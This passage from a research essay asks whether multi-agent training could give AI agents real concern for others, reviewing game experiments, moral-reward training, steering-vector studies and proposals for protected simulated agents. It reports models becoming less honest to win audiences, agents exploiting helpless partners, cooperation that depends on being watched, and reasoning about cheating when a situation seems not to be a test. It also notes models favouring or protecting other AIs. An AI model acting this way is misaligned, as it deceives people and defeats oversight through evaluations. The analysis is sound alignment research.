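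The method is also fragile. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greed, and with the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. If β is too large, agents can raise their credit by doing badly themselves, as the researchers observed. This works because the extra term multiplies two advantages, so it is positive when both are negative. A rule designed to encourage reciprocity could therefore reward agents for harming themselves and each other.

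### How these agents treat someone who never retaliates

The researchers report that the Advantage Alignment agents partly exploit partners that always cooperate. In Trust-and-Split they scored 44.9 points to the summed agents' 37.1, and in Split No-Comm they scored 134 to the constant cooperators' 102.7.

These averages include the two failed runs in each game. If the failed agents in Trust-and-Split played like ordinary greedy ones, which take 50.6 points and leave the summed agents 17.5, then the six successful agents must have averaged about 43 points against their partners' 44, which isn't exploitation. If the failed agents in Split No-Comm played like constant defectors, which get 141.7 points against a constant cooperator and leave it 68.3, then the successful agents averaged about 131 points to their partners' 114. They seem to have taken advantage of a helpless partner there, but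 much less than a greedy agent would.

The formula gives little reason to think that this restraint came from concern. Whether training pushes an agent to help depends on how well the agent itself has been doing, whoever was responsible. An agent that has done badly because its partner was ill or confused is pushed to harm that partner just as much as if the partner had cheated. The successful agents may have spared the constant cooperators because they had trained only with themselves and their own earlier versions, and so had little practice with a partner that puts up with anything. The constant cooperators they met in testing looked like the partners they knew. If they had trained with a more varied population, as the agents of Weis and colleagues did, they might have learned to pick out helpless partners.

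The clearest gain from this training is resistance to exploitation. Two agents trained this way also cooperate enough to be useful to each other, and a company whose assistant has to bargain with strangers would want both.

### Rewarding a model for moral behaviour

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, put the moral aim into the reward itself. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defected. The prompt described the two moves with meaningless labels, told the model what both players had done in the previous round, and asked it which move would get the highest score. The partner was either a copycat or another copy of the model that was also learning. The researchers compared four rewards:

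| Reward | What the model receives | What it learned against a copycat |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting on a partner that has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to defect on a cooperator |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | Mutual cooperation |
| Game and deontological | Its own points, minus 3 for defecting on a partner that has just cooperated | To cooperate about half the time, without defecting on a cooperator |

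The first row looks odd, since with these payoffs a selfish player does better by cooperating with a copycat if it values the next round at least one third as much as the current one. The model probably learned to defect because training rewarded each move only for its immediate result and ignored the partner's later reply.

The researchers also rewarded some models for their own points during the first half of training and gave them a moral reward during the second half. These models partly unlearned their selfish strategy. They cooperated less during training than models given moral rewards throughout, but played much like them in later tests. A developer could therefore undo some of the damage from a selfish reward, at least in a game this simple.

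Tennant and colleagues then tested whether the trained behaviour carried over to four other two-player games, including a stag hunt and Chicken, with new labels for the moves and a partner that played at random. The deontological models did best. Whatever the payoffs, they mostly defected after their partner defected and almost never after it cooperated. The utilitarian models cooperated nearly always, even in a game where defecting would have given a higher total payoff. They had been rewarded for the total payoff but, as in CoinRun, had learned the behaviour that maximised it in one particular game.

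Some of the transfer may also have had little to do with morality. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests they had partly learned to favour certain words. The models also tended to follow their trained pattern when the original labels appeared in prompts without payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous move. The main test used new labels, so a preference for the original words can't explain its results. But if the new prompts listed the moves in the same order as before, a utilitarian model that had only learned to pick the first one would have got exactly the same results.

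These models come closest to acquiring a new concern for others, because the utilitarian reward counts the partner's points whether or not the partner can do anything in return. But the concern came from the reward, as it did in the small networks with built-in social preferences, and the partner seems to have contributed very little. The prompt described the partner's last move in a sentence, so a developer could have penalised the same replies using invented histories and no partner.

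### Competing for an audience

Language models that work for businesses will often compete for people's attention, and researchers have also trained them to do this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. They then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

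Pope's formula describes almost exactly this process of training on the winning version and discarding the other. Here, the audience liked some things that weren't true. The table shows the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as harmful before training and after training with the second method.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
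| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nearly all the rates went up, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the truth. Only Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. With the simpler method, for example, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, or from about 9 to about 15 pitches in a set of 1,024, and its pitches won hardly any more customers than before.

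El and Zou asked people to choose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the description written after training in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the original product descriptions, so they couldn't tell when a pitch was false. They were like a partner in the prisoner's dilemma that can't tell when it has been cheated, and the reward favoured cheating them. Real customers sometimes return goods or complain. A simulation that included this might teach a model to be more honest, or only teach it which lies customers never discover. El and Zou's experiment has no repeated dealings and no partner to cooperate with, so it doesn't test a simulated childhood. It does show that a social reward can unintentionally make a model less honest, because the audience can approve of false claims.

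### Lessons from a simulated society

Another approach trains models on discussions instead of points. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, describes an early example called Stable Alignment, which was inspired by how people learn social norms and reach agreement by talking things over. Its designers had language models simulate social interactions and extracted training data from them. The method then has three parts: imitation, self-criticism and realignment. A later project extended the idea to longer conversations in which characters with different social roles try to reach goals.

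This resembles Aydin and colleagues' proposal to raise a model on rewritten text, because the model learns from a record of social life. Here the speakers also answer one another, so one can object to another's bad suggestion. The speakers are language models, however, and their objections draw on values they took from human writing and later training. A society like this could make those values more consistent or pass them to another model, but it's hard to see how it would supply a value that none of its members had. If the speakers are already decent, the method can preserve a good prior, and it avoids the pressure towards greed that comes with giving each agent its own points.

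Preserving a prior matters only if it lasts through later training. A developer might teach a model to behave well and then train it on tasks that reward only results. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes testing this with an open language model in two environments. In the first, human judgements determine which action earns a reward in each situation. The second is a sandbox that rewards the model for completing a task, however it behaves. Every model would train in both, some starting with the human judgements and others with the sandbox.

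The researchers would then count how many rounds in the sandbox it takes to undo the model's good behaviour, and how soon the model first breaks a rule. For models that started in the sandbox, they would measure how much human feedback it takes to undo what the models learned there. They expect a stronger penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour would help the good habits last.

"Socialisation" here means learning from human judgements, not from other agents, but the same design would suit a simulated childhood. Researchers could replace the human judgements with games such as Trust-and-Split, train some models with Advantage Alignment and others with a shared reward, and give a third group the same amount of training without co-players. They could then put all three groups through the sandbox and compare how long their habits lasted. Tennant and colleagues' half-and-half training is a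 small step in this direction, but it used the selfish reward first and the moral one second, which is the easier order for a developer.

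## How could care be told from strategy, and would it reach humans?

Counting the rounds it takes to undo a model's good habits would show how durable they are, but not why the model had them. A model that kept helping its partners might be following a routine, expect something in return, or care how the partners fared. To find out which, researchers need situations where these motives lead to different behaviour.

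### Five tests and what each motive predicts

In an ordinary repeated game, at least five kinds of agent can have the same record of cooperation. The first follows a fitted convention, a habit that suited its training partners. The second only wants points for itself, like the point-seeker from the first section. The third reciprocates, like the copycat. The fourth has a built-in social preference that gives other agents' points a fixed weight, and the fifth has other-regard.

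Each test in the table removes a possible reason for helping, or changes whom the agent can help.

| Test | Fitted convention | Self-interest | Reciprocity | Built-in social preference | Other-regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known last round | Carries on as in training | Defects | Cooperates if the partner just did | Cooperates if the weight is high enough | Cooperates |
| No observers | No change | Defects if only its reputation held it back | No change | No change | No change |
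| A partner who cannot repay or punish | Treats it like a training partner | Exploits it | Helps only if the partner has helped | Helps if the weight is high enough | Helps |
| A real cost to the agent | Ignores the cost | Pays only for a larger return | Pays as long as the partner does | Pays up to a fixed price | Pays more when the need is greater |
| A new kind of beneficiary | Hard to predict | Helps only if the newcomer is useful | Helps only if the newcomer has helped | Helps only if the formula counts the newcomer | Helps once it understands that the newcomer can fare well or badly |

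No single row of the table separates care for others from other causes of helping. An agent that always helps out of habit will also help in the last round, when nobody is watching, and when the partner is helpless. The table also simplifies, since a caring agent might still stop helping a partner who cheats. And it assumes that an agent trained with a social preference has learned the designers' formula exactly, but Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian models had not done so.

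How much an agent gives up to help is informative because habits don't usually depend on it. Suppose an agent gives its partner's points a weight of a and its own a weight of 1 − a. It will give up c points so that its partner gains b if ab > (1 − a)c, or b/c > (1 − a)/a. With a weight of 0.3, the partner has to gain more than 2.3 points for each point the agent gives up, and with a weight of 0.5, more than one. A researcher could work out the weight by raising c until the agent stopped helping. If the agent never stopped, it would probably be following a habit.

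People who care also have limits, but the limits depend on the other person's situation. Someone might give up a weekend for a friend in hospital but not for a friend who is bored. A fixed weight can't produce that difference unless the points already reflect how badly each friend needs the help.

### The last round

Researchers have run the last-round test on many language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes ten-round games whose length the models knew. People in such games typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% until the ninth, and fell to 0% in the tenth. Its written reasoning also shifted from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". This pattern matches the table's prediction for self-interest.

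Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 99% to 100% of the time at the start and 57% of the time in the tenth round. The paper suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even at the end. It also acknowledges that they may not be inclined to apply end-of-game reasoning to cooperation. Reciprocity is another possible explanation, since a copycat also cooperates in the last round if its partner cooperated in the round before. So the result counts against pure self-interest, but doesn't show which other motive explains it.

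A model may also cooperate at the end of a game because it hasn't thought ahead. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, while smaller models behaved the same either way. None reasoned backwards from the last round. The largest seems to have relied on a general association between open-ended games and cooperation. The newest Claude models are far more capable, so this explanation is less likely to apply to them.

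*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that cooperated even though each round had a 75% chance of being the last. The next round could therefore carry at most 0.25 of the weight of the current one. With the payoffs from the first section, a self-interested player needs a weight of at least 0.5 to cooperate, even with a partner that never forgives a defection. But the model wrote that it cooperated because cooperation tends to bring a higher total score and might build trust. If that explanation is accurate, the model cooperated because it misjudged its own interest, not out of generosity.

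The test also fails if the players don't know which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through the fifteenth and final round. Its first version compared these rates with what rational players would do if they knew the game's length. According to a correction, the prompts never mentioned the length, so continued cooperation could have been rational.

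In a single-round game, players have no earlier moves to respond to and no later rounds to influence. Tewolde and colleagues' models mostly defected in such games, but they were following instructions to maximise their own points, so this is weak evidence about any motives of their own.

Results for one model may not hold for its successor. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Google's newest models still defected at the end, so their higher average cooperation may not mean they had become kinder.

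### When nobody is watching

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate less when they have no reputation to protect. Each model played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with strangers whose public scores ranged from −5 to 5. In half the trials, the model was told that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half, that its choice was anonymous and would not be recorded.

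Models that reason before answering cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public, compared with 3.9 points for models trained to follow instructions without a separate reasoning stage. The reasoning models also sometimes defected more against a stranger with a score of 5 than against one with a score of 4, but only in private. Jung and colleagues suggest that these models may tend to exploit the most trustworthy partners when there are no consequences.

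Part of the reasoning models' cooperation therefore seems to depend on an audience. The partner's record had a much larger effect, since these models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones. The evidence comes from five small open models, and the researchers, who recorded every choice, could only tell them that nobody was watching.

Steady behaviour is not always a good sign either. Jung and colleagues also had the models play thirty rounds against programs designed to be generous or extortionate. Llama 3.1 8B was 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. A model that copied its partner would do the opposite, and it is hard to see why a model would care more about a partner that had just exploited it. Llama may tend to accommodate any partner.

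### Giving to someone who can do nothing

The dictator game comes closest to the test with a helpless partner, because the recipient cannot refuse the split or respond to it. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) gave the game to eight language models, using ten neutral wordings and up to 100 answers for each set-up. Most of the models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen was more inclined to keep money for itself.

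Some of this generosity depended on irrelevant details. Gemini gave away far more when the currency appeared as "BTC" than when it appeared as "Bitcoin". Longer background instructions, copied from commercial chatbots, made several models more generous at the same task. Gemini also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. The DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an equal split almost throughout.

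Consistent sharing still has several explanations. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers interpret gifts in this game as altruism, following a fairness norm, or concern for self-image. Einwiller and colleagues add that a model may have no self-interest to overcome, or may default to fairness as the safe answer.

The money was also imaginary, so the models lost nothing by giving it away. Nor did models lose anything real when Li and Shirado let them pay to punish a player who had wronged someone else. A selfish player would never pay, but GPT-4o paid in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. These choices show what the models treat as appropriate, but they don't show what the models would sacrifice.

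Helping is a real sacrifice only if it reduces something that training has made the agent pursue. A researcher could train a language model to finish tasks within a fixed number of steps, then let it use some of those steps to help another agent whose success earned the model nothing. None of these language model studies includes a test like this. Small agents trained for points suit the test better, because they have learned to seek the points they would give up.

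Some experiments on trained agents come close to the other tests. Baker turned off reward sharing and found reciprocity. Piche and colleagues paired their Advantage Alignment agents with partners that always cooperate, and the agents took some advantage of them. But neither experiment compared games with a known last round to open-ended games, or public choices to private ones.

There is no test with a new kind of beneficiary. Einwiller and colleagues varied the amount and the unit, including litres of water and kilograms of rice, but the recipient was always another participant. None of the models had to choose between helping a person and helping an AI, or decide what to leave for an animal.

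### Agents that recognise a test

Even a complete set of tests could mislead, because an agent that suspects a test has a selfish reason to pass it. Suppose it thinks there is a probability s that an opportunity to cheat is a test. If it is a test, cheating costs the agent L points, perhaps because its developers retrain it. If not, cheating gains it G points. A self-interested agent will behave well as long as sL ≥ (1 − s)G, which means

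s ≥ G/(G + L)

If cheating would gain 2 points and getting caught would lose 20, a purely strategic agent behaves well whenever it thinks the chance of a test is at least 9%. If cheating would gain 1,000 points, the chance has to be at least 98%. It could pass thousands of small tests and still cheat when the stakes were enormous and the situation looked real. Researchers can't easily stage such a situation, and a capable agent might realise that.

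Cannell's final-choice test has the same problem, which is why he wants to raise agents that have no concept of a simulation. Language models' training data includes descriptions of the experiments researchers run on them. When Li and Shirado ran ten-round games, they didn't tell the models that the games would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from the literature that cooperation is the best choice in repeated games. A model could likewise recognise a dictator game and give the answer that people usually praise.

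### Looking inside the model

Researchers have therefore started to look for the internal activity that produces generous choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, which often correspond to recognisable ideas. The experiment had four main steps:

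1. The researchers gave the model a dictator game with 100 units of money, calling it a "generous" decision maker in one prompt and a "selfish" one in another. It gave away 49.1% and 22.1%, compared with 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.
2. They picked out 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total, that most consistently differed between the two prompts.
3. They swapped the activity of these features between the prompts. The model became less generous under the "generous" prompt and more generous under the "selfish" one.
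4. They combined the differences into a single adjustment, called a steering vector, and added it to the model's activity during other games.

In the third step, the features that mattered most also tend to be active when the model solves problems in several stages. Swapping them reduced giving under the "generous" prompt by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a random set of other features from the 2,048. In the fourth step, the vector worked in games that weren't used to find it. In a trust game, where an investor hands over money in the hope of getting some back, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. Steering towards generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering the other way lowered it to 2.8%. The vector hardly affected the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just pushing all numbers up or down.

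This is better evidence than a record of gifts, because it shows that some of the same internal features influence several kinds of social decision. But the researchers found the features by giving the model a character to play, so the features may represent what a generous character would do. There is also doubt from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Steering towards generosity raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept. A responder that cared about the proposer would accept a low offer, since rejecting it leaves the proposer with nothing. The vector seems closer to a preference for equal shares than to concern for the other player.

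In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model towards altruism similarly raised its average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. Weak steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but strong steering in that direction also raised its gifts. At extreme settings, the model's stated reasons sometimes didn't match its choices. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found such problems more widely in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering worked on average with all seven kinds of prompt they used to build the vectors, but its effect varied greatly between individual cases and was often the opposite of what they intended.

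Evidence of care would be more convincing if researchers found an internal representation of how well the other party is doing that made the agent more helpful as the other's need grew. Finding it would not be enough, because a strategic agent also needs to represent its partner's situation. Researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether this changed the agent's behaviour when helping brought no return. Zhang and colleagues studied a model as its developer released it. Repeating their experiment before and after multi-agent training would show whether the training had changed anything besides behaviour.

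### Whom the agent would care about

An agent that passed all these tests with other agents might still not care about humans, which is the outcome Byrnes fears. *Half-baked alignment idea* also came to treat this as a key danger, because humans are very different from the agents in a simulation and would probably be among the more belligerent agents an AI meets. An AI that had learned to treat others according to their conduct might not treat humans well.

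Language models already show some signs of favouring other AIs. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that models choosing between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, tended to prefer the language model's. The models could simply prefer a familiar style of writing, without any regard for the writer, but people competing with machines to be chosen by a model would still lose out. In 2026, researchers reported that AI models sometimes act to protect other models, which some call peer-preservation. The protective models might have learned this from human stories about loyalty, so it doesn't show that training among agents would strengthen it.

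### Training with those who cannot repay

Some people who hope social training could work want to put stand-ins for humans into the training population. The simplest version adds weak agents that can never return a favour. Others would add animals, including some that are hostile but too weak to do much damage. An agent that learned to treat these hostile animals gently would have learned something it couldn't learn from reciprocity.

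The agents would still need a reason to learn to care. If each agent is rewarded individually, training with helpless partners teaches it to exploit them. *Half-baked alignment idea* therefore proposes two kinds of agent. The simulation can copy the inner state of some agents and bring them back after they die, but it can't do this for the rest, which represent humans. Whenever an agent that can't be copied is harmed, all the other agents lose points.

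Suppose an agent could gain 2 points by robbing one of these protected agents, but every agent would then lose 6 points. The robber would end up 4 points worse off. It would also be worth spending up to 6 points to stop another agent from committing the robbery, so the agents have a reason to police one another. But the penalty doesn't depend on what the protected agents want. An agent could avoid it by locking them up somewhere safe, even if that left them miserable. There is also no reward for helping them, so an agent that stayed out of their way would do just as well as one that looked after them.

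The author also suggests assigning each agent's visible features at random, so that appearance would reveal nothing about behavior and agents should learn to judge others by their choices. This fits awkwardly with the penalty, which is meant to make agents give special protection to others because of what they are. Random features also remove only superficial cues. Humans differ from AIs in ways that affect what an AI can gain from them, such as how slowly they think and how little they can do to retaliate, and agents would still have a reason to notice these differences.

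A commenter on the post asked how the AI would tell an intelligent agent from a rock. A simulation can label each protected agent. But as in CoinRun, an agent that always found the label and the vulnerable agent together could learn to respect only the label, which real people don't have. Another option, suggested by a participant in the discussion, is to include realistic models of humans. The quality of these models would be limited by the data used to build them, which was also the weakness of Laidlaw and colleagues' imitation builders.

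All these proposals assume that kindness towards weak simulated agents would carry over to people. Nobody in the discussion proposes an experiment to test this, but a modest one would be easy to run. Researchers could train agents with several kinds of weak partner that look different and are helpless in different ways, and reward the agents for those partners' welfare. They could then remove that reward and introduce a new kind of weak partner. If the agents exploited the newcomer, their kindness would have failed to carry over even across a much smaller gap than the one between a simulated creature and a person. If they helped it, researchers could make the newcomers stranger and helping a greater sacrifice until the agents stopped.
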